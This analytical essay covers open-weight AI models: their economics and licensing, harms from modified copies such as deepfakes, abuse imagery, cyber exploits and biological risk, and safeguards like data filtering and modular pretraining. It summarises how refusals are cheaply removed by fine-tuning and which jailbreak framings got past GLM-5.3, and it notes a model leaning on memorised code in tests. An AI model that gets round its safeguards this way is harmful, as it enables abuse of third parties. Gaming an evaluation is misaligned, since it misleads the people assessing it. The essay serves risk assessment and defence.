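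Open weights reduce this cost somewhat. A new developer can study a published model's design, or start from its weights and train them further. But published models have become less informative. Longpre and colleagues found that the share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Contracts can also restrict this kind of reuse. Databricks forbids customers who use Kimi models on its platform to build competing models with them, although the licence on K3's downloadable weights does not.

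A newcomer also has very little time to earn its money back. Zhang and colleagues measured how quickly models lose value with age. A model's weights don't wear out, so it loses value only when better alternatives arrive. They tracked the share of OpenRouter's revenue that went to each model that was near the frontier when it joined the platform, starting four weeks after launch. The typical share halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from rival companies took about four fifths of the lost share. Price cuts on existing models had almost no effect. The price of a given level of capability fell by about 71% a year because new models offered more for the money.

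If developers' revenue keeps growing about as fast as it has, a model's total revenue, discounted to the present, is 0.53 to 0.65 times its annualized sales one month after launch. If 60% of that revenue remains after running costs, a model that cost $500m to train needs annualized sales of $1.3bn to $1.6bn within a month of launch to cover its training cost.

An established developer can survive the rapid decline of its models more easily than a new one. It can build several models on one expensive base and reuse its data, methods and staff for the next. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a developer's lead over its rivals shrinks by 39% to 50% a year, much more slowly than any one model declines. Developers therefore outlast their individual models. Only three developers held more than 5% of paid revenue in the last year with complete data, and Anthropic had the largest share in 106 of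 116 weeks.

OpenRouter's data probably overstate the speed of the decline. Its customers can switch models easily, half of its classified traffic is programming, and customers with large corporate contracts are absent. Its total revenue also grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier model's first year, so a model could lose nearly all of its share and still earn about as much as before. If total revenue had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, the typical model's revenue would have fallen by 67% to 78%.

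### Cheap access now and better models later

Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the capability gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. Application developers gain because they have a better cheap alternative. In the same study, Zhang and colleagues put this gain at 18% to 49% of annual spending on paid models, depending on how strongly customers respond to price. If that spending were $10bn, the gain would be $1.8bn to $4.9bn a year.

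Closed developers can invest too much in improving their models, because part of the profit from a better model comes from customers they take from each other, which is no gain to society. They can also invest too little, because application developers get more out of an improvement than they pay for, and closed developers don't count that benefit. In the study, the second effect is larger, so companies invest too little.

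| | With a gap of 0.76 | With a gap of 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| Market share of the open alternative | 19% | 39% |
| Market share of each of three closed developers | 27% | 20% |
| Profit taken from rivals for every $100 of benefit the developer doesn't count | $74 | $51 |
| How much more an improvement is worth to society than to its developer | 17% | 34% |

(The market shares on the right and the final 34% follow from the study's formulas.) As the open alternative improves, more people use it, so an improved closed model draws a larger share of its new customers from it. Since the alternative sells at cost, no one loses profit when customers leave it. A smaller share of the closed developer's gain then comes at a rival's expense, and the gap between the improvement's value to society and its value to the developer widens.

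Cheap access therefore weakens the incentive to train new models, as in the earlier example of a developer that would not train a $7m model if it had to publish it. Developers that release open weights face this problem too, because other hosts can sell their models at cost. Patents are meant to solve the same problem, but a closed developer gets its protection by keeping the weights on its own servers.

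The numbers are weak evidence of how serious the conflict is. In the model, the alternative to the closed developers is a single open-weight model sold at cost, but in the data behind the 19% it is a mixture of free services, small models and models that the researchers could not match to benchmark scores. DeepSeek's main models count among the paid rivals in that data. The calculation also holds rivals' investment plans fixed, although a closed developer that sees open models catching up might spend more to stay ahead. Zhang and colleagues test this with a simple game between two developers and still find that the developers release new models less often than would be best for society. For some release costs, however, their method finds no stable outcome.

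They also leave out harm to third parties. If more capable models cause enough damage to third parties, an improvement could be worth less to society than to its developer, and a weaker incentive to invest would then be a benefit.

### How an open release can protect its sponsor

The licence for a published model may make it harder for other businesses to enter the market. Moonshot AI's licence for K3 lets most application developers use the model inside their own organisation or build it into a product without paying, although very large products must display its name. The terms are stricter for hosts, which need a separate agreement with Moonshot for any commercial use of the model once their corporate group's revenue exceeds $20m. That threshold includes revenue unrelated to K3. A host with $19m in sales, only $1m of it from K3, would therefore need Moonshot's consent as soon as the rest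 of its business grew by slightly more than $1m.

Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot has used this position to seek a share of American cloud companies' revenue, and has signed similar agreements with smaller platforms, according to Outlook Business. Its previous model, Kimi K2, had easier terms, with a licence that added only a requirement that large businesses display the name (Willison, 2026). A host that builds its business on one Kimi model therefore can't count on the same terms for the next.

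A free model can also discourage other companies from training their own. A start-up can't charge much for a model that is no better than K3, and it would need hundreds of millions of dollars to offer a better one. Even with equally good technology, a start-up that sells only models can't compete for long with a company that has other income, such as Alibaba with its cloud business, and can give models away for years. Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team may be starting a new concentration of power in open models.

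So far, the leading open-weight developers have not held a secure position. Two DeepSeek models accounted for more than half of open-weight use on OpenRouter in late 2024, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. A year later no single model had more than a quarter, because Qwen, MiniMax, Moonshot and OpenAI had all released strong competitors. This competition also limits what Moonshot can demand from hosts. If another developer publishes a model nearly as good under a freer licence, hosts can offer it instead.

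## How modified models harm people who never used them

A clinic can download an open-weight model and modify it to take notes. Someone else can use the same steps to make a harmful tool and share it. People who use that tool can then harm others who had no dealings with them or with the person who made it.

Suppose a man fine-tunes an image generator on holiday photographs that a former colleague posted online, and uploads the modified model to a website, labeled with her name. Two hundred strangers download it and make nude pictures of her, and one of them sends the pictures to her employer. The company that published the generator doesn't know any of this happened. The woman may find out about the pictures but will probably never learn who trained the model or who used it.

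### From download to damage

Modifying a model can add an ability, as when a man teaches an image generator what his colleague looks like, or remove its refusals. Removing refusals has been cheap for years. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed the refusals of a Llama 2 model with 13 billion weights for less than $200, without damaging its general abilities. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) did the same to a model with 70 billion weights in half an hour on one chip. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers removed GLM-5.3's refusals in September 2026. The first attempt cost about $4,400 in computing. It cut refusals from more than 90% of harmful requests to 2% or 3% on two standard tests and 12% on a third, and the model lost almost none of its ability. The hosting company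 Donweb gives more figures from these tests in an article also called *GLM-5.3*.

Most people who want a copy of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed don't have to pay to make one, because several developers published theirs within days of the model's release. If 1,000 people use a copy that cost $4,400 to make, the cost is $4.40 per user. Sharing also lets people who lack the skill to modify a model misuse one that someone else modified without meaning harm. A hobbyist might remove the refusals because the model wouldn't write violent fiction, and an extortionist who couldn't have removed them can then download the result.

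Removing refusals does not make a model more capable. A weak model without refusals will give bad advice. The danger of a modified copy depends mostly on what the original model could do and on whether anyone trains the copy further for a harmful purpose.

Hosted fine-tuning carries a related risk. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, harmless training data could weaken a model's safeguards somewhat, so a customer can cause the problem by accident. But a provider can inspect the training data, test the finished model and delete it. The customer never receives a file to pass on, so a bad copy stays with one account unless the customer shares that too. (Developers of open weights are trying to make their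 models harder to modify in the first place.)

### Measuring what a release adds

It is fairly easy to show that a modified model can do something harmful, but harder to show that it has increased harm. The marginal-risk framework of Kapoor and colleagues sets out steps for assessing the increase. An analyst first names the threat, meaning who would do what to whom, then estimates how much of it would happen without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst next examines the evidence about what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt to any new risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties.

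For the nude pictures, the baseline would include fakes people already make with photo-editing software or a careless hosted service. For a cyberattack, it would include flaws attackers can find or buy without the model. A test in which a model writes a working exploit helps describe the threat but does not establish this baseline. Attackers may already have had enough exploits, or may have lacked something else, such as a way to turn stolen data into money.

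Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework in 2024 and judged the marginal risk from open models to be considerable for sexual images of real people and low for the automated discovery of software flaws. The evidence on images has since become stronger. Their judgement about software concerned much weaker models than GLM-5.3, so it is weak evidence of the risk today.

### Sexual images of real people

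The best-documented harm comes from image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, examined the public descriptions of adapted image models on the repositories Civitai and Hugging Face. It found almost 35,000 models fine-tuned to reproduce an identifiable person, most of them on Civitai. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models. Some subjects were global celebrities, but others had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer.

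That is an average of about 430 downloads per model, though models of a few famous women probably account for a large share. The researchers worked from descriptions and download counts, so they could not count pictures or victims. Many, but not all, of the descriptions signalled a sexual purpose, and one download can lead to thousands of pictures or to none. Still, these numbers measure something much closer to harm than a laboratory score does, because somebody chose each of these women as a subject and other people chose to download the result.

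Open weights made most of this possible. A company that hosts its own generator can refuse to train it on a stranger's face and can delete such a model for everyone, while a repository of downloadable models can delete only its own copy. Civitai, one such repository, banned models of real people in May 2025 under pressure from payment companies. In July, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (2025) reported that users had moved thousands of them to Hugging Face.

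A hosted model can do the same damage if its provider lets it. Around the start of 2026, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (*Grok floods X with sexualized images*, 2026) estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. For at least those eleven days, many people who might otherwise have used a modified open model had an easier substitute that needed no modification. xAI then restricted the feature.

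The evidence on child abuse imagery comes mainly from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and works to get it removed. For its 2023 report, *How AI is being used to create child sexual abuse imagery*, its analysts counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. They examined the 11,108 most likely to be illegal and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. Offenders were fine-tuning open image generators on pictures of real children and running the generators on their own machines, where no provider could see what they made.

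The Foundation found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. It placed 65% of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category. Its analysts said in July 2025 that offenders appeared to be fine-tuning freely available video models on abuse footage.

Better searching may account for some of the increase, but it is unlikely to explain a 260-fold rise in one year. A finished video doesn't usually show which model made it. The Foundation has also described a survivor it calls Olivia, whom police rescued as a child. Offenders trained a model on images of her abuse and shared it for free, so strangers can now make unlimited new ones, whereas without the model they would have had only the existing images.

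This imagery is the clearest case of a harm that open release has increased, although nobody has calculated how much less of it there would be if no developer had published an image generator's weights. There would probably be much less, at least of children and private individuals, because most hosted services refuse such requests and can report the people who make them.

### What GLM-5.3 can do in tests

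Most of the evidence on cyberattacks measures what a model can do. According to Axios, Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, so the model could already help with attacks when people downloaded it.

Anthropic published its tests of GLM-5.3 on 29 September 2026, and the security firm Irregular published its own a month later. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's tests. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026) adds a comparison with one of OpenAI's models.

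| Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: write a complete exploit for a known flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic: take full control of a program, on 100 tasks based on open-source software | 4% of attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2: none |
| Irregular: carry out a simulated attack with several stages | 3 of 13 scenarios, at least once each | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a separate test with different scenarios |

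Most of the attention went to the comparison between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, which did about equally well on the Chrome test, since a gap of six exploits in 410 attempts could easily be chance. GLM-5.2 is a more useful comparison for marginal risk, because anyone could download it from June, while most attackers never had Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from the public. GLM-5.2 did not take full control of a program in any attempt, whereas GLM-5.3 did so in 4% of attempts. That difference is a better measure of what the newer release added to the abilities of someone working without supervision, although it measures capability rather than harm.

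Anthropic also had an expert use GLM-5.3 to attack a popular browser. In a day, with less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's maker. This test is stronger evidence than a benchmark because the software was real and the flaws were new, though a less skilled person might not have got so far.

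In simulated tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards, a false story about an authorised security exercise got past them in 64% of attempts, and interfering with the model's reasoning worked in 92%. The copy without refusals complied every time. Fasano and colleagues write that none of these techniques worked on Claude models with safeguards. The simulations did not run any code, so they show how often the model agreed to help but not whether an attack would have worked.

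The official version of GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. Other recent Chinese models behave similarly. CAISI reports that when British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or carry out offensive operations. CAISI had also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help with exploits. An attacker may therefore have little need for a modified copy for this kind of work, whereas someone has to fine-tune an image model before it can harm a particular person.

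The scores may overstate what GLM-5.3 could do to unfamiliar software. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them, the model drew on the original code, which it remembered from training, in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. In some of those runs, memory only supported a finding that the model had already made. A company's private code isn't in the training data, so the model would have less information to work with. The Chrome test could have the same weakness because it uses known flaws. The comparison with Mythos Preview would be less affected if both models were trained on much the same code.

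In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne. This roughly agrees with *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in which Britain's AI Security Institute put two earlier open models four to seven months behind. So Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the dangers of open models, was not the only organisation to find GLM-5.3 strong.

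An attack also needs a victim who hasn't yet fixed the flaw. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser as source code before the updated browser reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, had GLM-5.3 study the published fixes, identify the flaws in the old code and write an attack on it. The model did this for six recent Firefox releases, and the attack cost about $1,000 in computing. An attacker could have stolen files, saved passwords and the cookies that keep people logged in to websites from anyone who visited the attacker's page with the old version.

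This experiment gives more direct evidence of harm than the benchmarks do, because it describes a period when real users are exposed. But the attacker would still have to get people to visit the page before the update arrived, and then use what the page had stolen. The experiment did not test whether criminals could do this on a large scale, or whether they would find it easier than emailing fake invoices.

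### Why so few attacks lead back to a model

By October, people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for more than a month, and nobody had publicly traced a serious attack to it. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *The cyber risk discourse is broken* on 6 October that GLM-5.3 had by all measures reached the level at which people had expected a catastrophe from Mythos, and that there was little public evidence that much had changed. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. Incidents would have increased, he thought, but as an acceleration of an existing trend rather than a sudden jump.

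His argument rightly treats the warnings as a testable prediction. If open-weight models had crippled banks, hospitals or power grids within weeks of the release, people would have noticed, even if investigators could not identify the model responsible. The absence of such damage in those weeks is therefore evidence against the most alarming forecasts.

It is often hard to tell whether a modified model was used in an ordinary crime. A hacked company may find malicious code and traces of an intruder, but these do not normally show whether a person or a model wrote the code, or which model. The provider of a hosted model has a record of the attacker's requests, but if the attacker ran a downloaded copy, the only record may be on the attacker's own computer.

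According to Donweb's summary, Lambert also points out that closed models account for most of the known attacks involving AI. The public record of these attacks cannot show whether open or closed models do more harm, because much of it comes from companies such as Anthropic, which search their own logs and publish what they find. Nobody can do the same for open models, so closed models would dominate the record even if criminals used both kinds equally.

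A lack of traced attacks rules out more if investigators publicly link a larger share of GLM-5.3 attacks to the model. If they link one in twenty, there is a 36% chance that 20 attacks would all go untraced. For 200 attacks, the chance is less than one in 20,000, so a lack of traced attacks would be strong evidence against there having been 200. But if investigators link only one in 200, there is a 37% chance that 200 attacks would all go untraced. Nobody knows the real rate. It was probably lower in early October than it will be later, because victims can take months to discover an intrusion and longer to investigate it.

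In the following weeks, researchers and companies disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab, and people began to speak of a "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his earlier view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted to being nervous about it. He also conceded that "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) sounded much more worried in *Cybersecurity Monday*. They compared the moment to the early days of COVID and listed recent incidents, including a $6.34 billion loss at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies.

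Such a list does not measure how much harm open-weight models added. One item, a halt to air traffic after a router upgrade, was an accident rather than an attack. Hackers were robbing cryptocurrency exchanges long before GLM-5.3. The rise in disclosed flaws is also ambiguous, because defenders use AI too and report what they find. More disclosures could mean that software is becoming safer, if people install the fixes quickly enough.

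A better test would use the same delay as the Firefox experiment. If open-weight models help attackers, then after each strong release attackers should start exploiting newly fixed flaws sooner than before. The change should be larger for open-source software, where anyone can read the fix, than for closed software, where a model has to work out the fix from the finished program. This test would not identify the model behind any one attack, and attackers who use hosted models would make the result less clear. But it would measure a change in harm, which none of the tests of GLM-5.3 does. For now, the evidence supports the claim that GLM-5.3's release caused no obvious disaster in its first two months, but it does not establish whether the release caused ten additional break-ins or a thousand.

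### Biological weapons

Concern about biology is based on projected harm. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* described biological risk as more hypothetical and the exposure of computer systems as "far more tangible". The absence of an attack is less reassuring in biology than in cybersecurity, because the feared biological event might happen once in decades and kill a great many people.

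Early work often lacked a useful baseline. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues gave participants two versions of a Llama 2 model and asked them to find out how to obtain a dangerous virus. The original mostly refused, while the version modified to remove refusals helped. This showed that the modification had worked, but not that participants learned more than they would have with a search engine, which is the comparison that matters for marginal risk.

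OpenAI used better baselines before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled, well-funded attacker. They removed the model's refusals and trained it to do as well as possible on biology tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser. They trained another version on hacking exercises, then compared the results with those of other open and closed models.

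The modified gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered and had rated below its threshold for high capability. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI decided to release gpt-oss partly because it concluded that doing so would not substantially advance what people could already do with open weights.

This comes closer to marginal risk than most studies do, because it measures what an attacker would gain over the available substitutes. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and the tests measured written answers, not laboratory work. Small increases in risk can also add up unnoticed if each developer compares its model only with the last one published. Comparing every release with a fixed baseline as well, such as what people could do with the internet alone in 2023, would show the total increase.

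*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. They attempted harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic code. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

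So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit. It also used models from mid-2025, and today's are far better. Still, it measured added ability with a proper control group, and its results suggest that a model's high score on a biology test may not translate into success in the lab. Repeating the trial with current models, including a modified open-weight one, would be more useful than collecting more test scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it used for comparison, which is some reason to repeat the trial soon.

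### Who bears the losses

The woman in the fake pictures bears most of the harm. She may lose her job, pay for therapy, or spend months asking websites to delete the images. To recover anything, she has to find out who did it, prove it, and hope that the person can pay. Suppose she loses $40,000 and has a 20% chance of identifying the culprit, and if she does, a 30% chance that the culprit has the money. Even if she were certain to win in court, she could expect to recover only $2,400, so she would be better off not suing if a lawyer costs $15,000.

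(These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem.) One person trained the file, another hosted it, and others made and sent the pictures, so each can blame someone else. The developer of the original image generator can say it never knew about any of them. Getting the pictures deleted may prevent further harm, but it does not compensate the victim for harm already done. Children in abuse images are in a worse position because the offenders are anonymous and scattered across many countries, and new images can appear for the rest of a victim's life.

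The losses from a cyberattack usually spread beyond the company attacked. The company pays for the investigation and repairs, though insurance may cover part of the bill. Its customers may lose personal records, and if someone opens a credit account in a customer's name two years later, it will be very hard to prove that the details came from that break-in rather than another. A new model that makes exploits easier to develop also burdens people who are never attacked. The volunteers who maintain free software have to work faster, and every business that uses their software has to install updates sooner, with nobody to compensate them.

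An engineered epidemic would cause losses for almost everyone, and nobody could pay for them. The attacker and the model's developer would each have only a tiny fraction of the money needed. If the damage came to $1 trillion, a developer that paid $10 billion would cover 1% of it.

Even a victim who can identify a defendant able to pay damages would need to show that a particular model contributed to the harm. The provider of a hosted model has records of who asked for what until it deletes them, and a court may be able to order it to hand them over. If the model was a downloaded copy, the victim usually has no such records to request.

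## Making released weights harder to misuse

People harmed by a downloaded model can rarely recover their losses, so it matters whether the developer can prevent some of the harm before publishing the weights. The developer can't supervise users after release, but it decides what information the published model contains and which requests it is trained to refuse.

### What survives a download

The classifiers that check a hosted model's requests and answers are separate programs and are not part of the weights file. The developer can publish them too, but anyone who runs the model themselves can trivially disable them, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a guide that Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, says the same of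 software that marks text or pictures as AI-generated.

Companies that host open-weight models can add their own classifiers, but they don't have to, and a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another.

Refusals survive a download because the developer trains them into the weights. But training a model to refuse a question usually leaves the answer in the weights too, and a little fine-tuning can bring it out. This is why removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost only about $4,400. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A developer can therefore only hope to make removing them expensive, and the methods below differ mainly in how much work an attacker must do.

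### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing dangerous information from a model's training data is meant to keep the model from learning it and later revealing it. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents about biology that might help someone make a weapon. A program searched every document for words from a list, such as "pathogen", and kept the 91% or so that contained hardly any of them. The strictest filter removed all the rest. A milder one used a small classifier to keep the harmless documents among them for the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

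The researchers then asked the models about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they couldn't compare a list of possible answers. But they did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the missing subjects, in up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

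The 10,000-step attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. O'Brien and colleagues admit that a few thousand more steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good training material to be the larger obstacle, because the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make. A well-funded group could afford that, but it would also need experts willing to help.

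An attacker can get around filtering without fine-tuning the model. O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models 1,000 questions, each with a summary of a paper containing the answer. The models did well because they could understand biology they had never learned. An attacker who has the right papers, or gives the model a search tool, can therefore supply the missing facts. The researchers reply that such an attacker could read the papers without the model. That is a good answer for a single fact, but a model that can combine hundreds of papers might help a novice much more than a search engine would.

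It is also unclear how well the result applies to frontier models. The unfiltered model in these experiments answered only about half of the questions on the standard biology test, and a much more capable model might work out the missing facts from related ones. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt at filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. They suspect that the details of the filter matter, but developers seldom publish enough to check. Even so, the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes filtering as currently the hardest safeguard to remove after release.

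Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for attitudes. A model needs particular documents to learn which mutations help a virus spread, whereas it can pick up rudeness almost anywhere in its training data. Filtering also can't stop people from teaching a model new things after its release. For example, a man can teach an image generator his colleague's face using photographs he supplies himself.

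### Training a model to resist modification

Developers can also try to suppress knowledge that a model already has. Circuit breaking, for example, trains the model so that dangerous subjects disrupt its internal processing but other subjects do not. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their own models, and before any tampering it worked about as well as filtering.

The safeguard then failed quickly when the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text. An attacker would need no dangerous material to break it, and a clinic could break it by accident while teaching the model to write medical notes. The researchers left out a related method, which trains a model against simulated tampering, because others had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

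Other methods of making a model "unlearn" a subject have done little better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues noted in a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* that attackers could reverse them by fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (July 2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues tested a method that makes a model as uncertain as possible about a forbidden subject. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens restored most of what the model had seemed to lose. Fine-tuning probably works because these methods hide knowledge without erasing it.

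Circuit breaking may still be useful when combined with filtering. It stopped models from using dangerous passages in the prompt, which filtering alone could not do. But when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models before supplying the passages, every defence they tested failed, including the combination.

### Putting dangerous abilities in a removable part

Filtering training data leaves every user, including vaccine researchers, with a model that lacks the filtered knowledge. Roland and colleagues, most of them at AE Studio and two at Anthropic, tried to train a single model that could later be split into versions with and without such knowledge. They added small modules to each layer, one for each sensitive subject. Text about virology activated the virology module and always trained it, but trained the shared part of the model only half the time. Ordinary text trained mainly the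 shared part. Deleting the virology module removed much of what the model had learned about virology.

The experiment used a model with 800 million weights and a removable module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. With a module deleted, the model did about as poorly on that subject as one trained on filtered data, and nearly as well as an ordinary model on everything else. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. One training run also provides all 16 combinations of the four modules, whereas filtering needs a separate run for each.

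The modules were especially helpful when the researchers labelled only half of the training data. A filter lets unlabelled dangerous documents through, so the filtered model predicted text on the forbidden subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. For the modular model, the figure was 60%. This is a real advantage, because no filter catches everything. (Even 60% sounds high, but much of what it takes to predict the next word of a virology paper is ordinary English.)

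A developer that publishes such a model has to delete the dangerous modules from the file, because anyone with the weights could switch disabled modules back on. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for vetted users, combining open weights for most abilities with gated access to a few. In the statement Anthropic published in July, Dario Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open weights safer. The arrangement would also suit Anthropic commercially, because it already sells the abilities that would stay gated.

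The evidence for modular training is weaker than the evidence for filtering. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with about 1/600 as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. They measured how well the models predicted text, not whether the models could carry out tasks, and their largest model was about 1/560 the size of Kimi K3. They also don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. They concede that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, there may be no method that separates them cleanly.

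### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

Moonshot ran into this difficulty in October 2026, when it tried to reduce a commercial model's hacking ability before publishing the weights. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 given much more of the later training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as this training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in a general collection of training text and to security exercises among the practice tasks. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming work.

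Moonshot then gave two versions of the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and asked them to write exploits that would run an attacker's code. The version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the published version succeeded on 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

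The score rose by 48 points from one model to the next with filtering and would have risen by 57.5 without it, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Filtering doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but an attacker isn't limited to three attempts. If all the tasks were equally hard and each attempt were independent, five attempts with the filtered model would succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one. But there are probably some tasks the filtered model can't do, however often it tries.

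The most plausible explanation is that hacking and programming use largely the same skills. To write an exploit, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the program handles unexpected input, try something, and learn from the error, much as a programmer does when fixing a bug. Virology is different because a model can be very good at programming or medical notes without knowing how to alter a virus.

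But Moonshot's result is only a partial test of filtering, because the company filtered the later stages of training, after K3 had already learned about security. The extra practice may have taught the model to use that knowledge better, or the filter may have missed some material. Removing security texts from the start of training, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology, might lower the score further. It might also make the model worse at writing secure code, but nobody seems to have measured this.

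The model retained considerable hacking ability after filtering. On 8 December, Britain's AI Security Institute published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026), which describes tests of the released model on simulated networks. K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three of them, and neither model completed the hardest one. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that the testers did not need to modify K3.1 Pro or trick it, because it refused none of the tasks. Each successful attack cost about $42.

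According to Maier, Moonshot says it does not want open weights to extend the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The British tests fit this fairly well, since Mythos 5 came out in June and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out in November. But only vetted users can access Mythos 5, so an attacker who couldn't pass the vetting gained more from K3.1 Pro than Moonshot's comparison suggests.

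Moonshot still deserves some credit for publishing a comparison with and without the filter, which few developers do. Outsiders can't repeat it, because the test is Moonshot's own and Moonshot didn't release the unfiltered version. They could at least run K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, a different test on which K3 scored 32% when CAISI ran it, to check how much better the new model is at hacking than K3.

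### What safeguards cost honest users

Most application developers would lose little if a model lacked knowledge of dangerous biology. A clinic's note-taking tool doesn't need information on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filtering may even save such businesses trouble. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning did not restore the missing knowledge, so the clinic could adapt the model without checking each time whether it had broken that safeguard.

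A vaccine company would lose more. Like attackers, it and other honest specialists could get around the filter by putting papers into the prompt, but this is slower and costs more per request than using a model that already knows the field. The strictest filter also removed over 8% of the documents, many of them harmless, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss.

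Removing dangerous capabilities probably hurts legitimate users much more in cybersecurity, where testers need working exploits. Moonshot argues that open access helps people who audit old code that rarely gets a security review. These auditors would have lost a useful tool if the company had somehow brought the score back down to 33%, and the model might have become less useful to ordinary programmers too. A developer that competes on programming scores has little reason to accept that loss, so companies will probably filter most thoroughly in fields like biology, where few customers notice.

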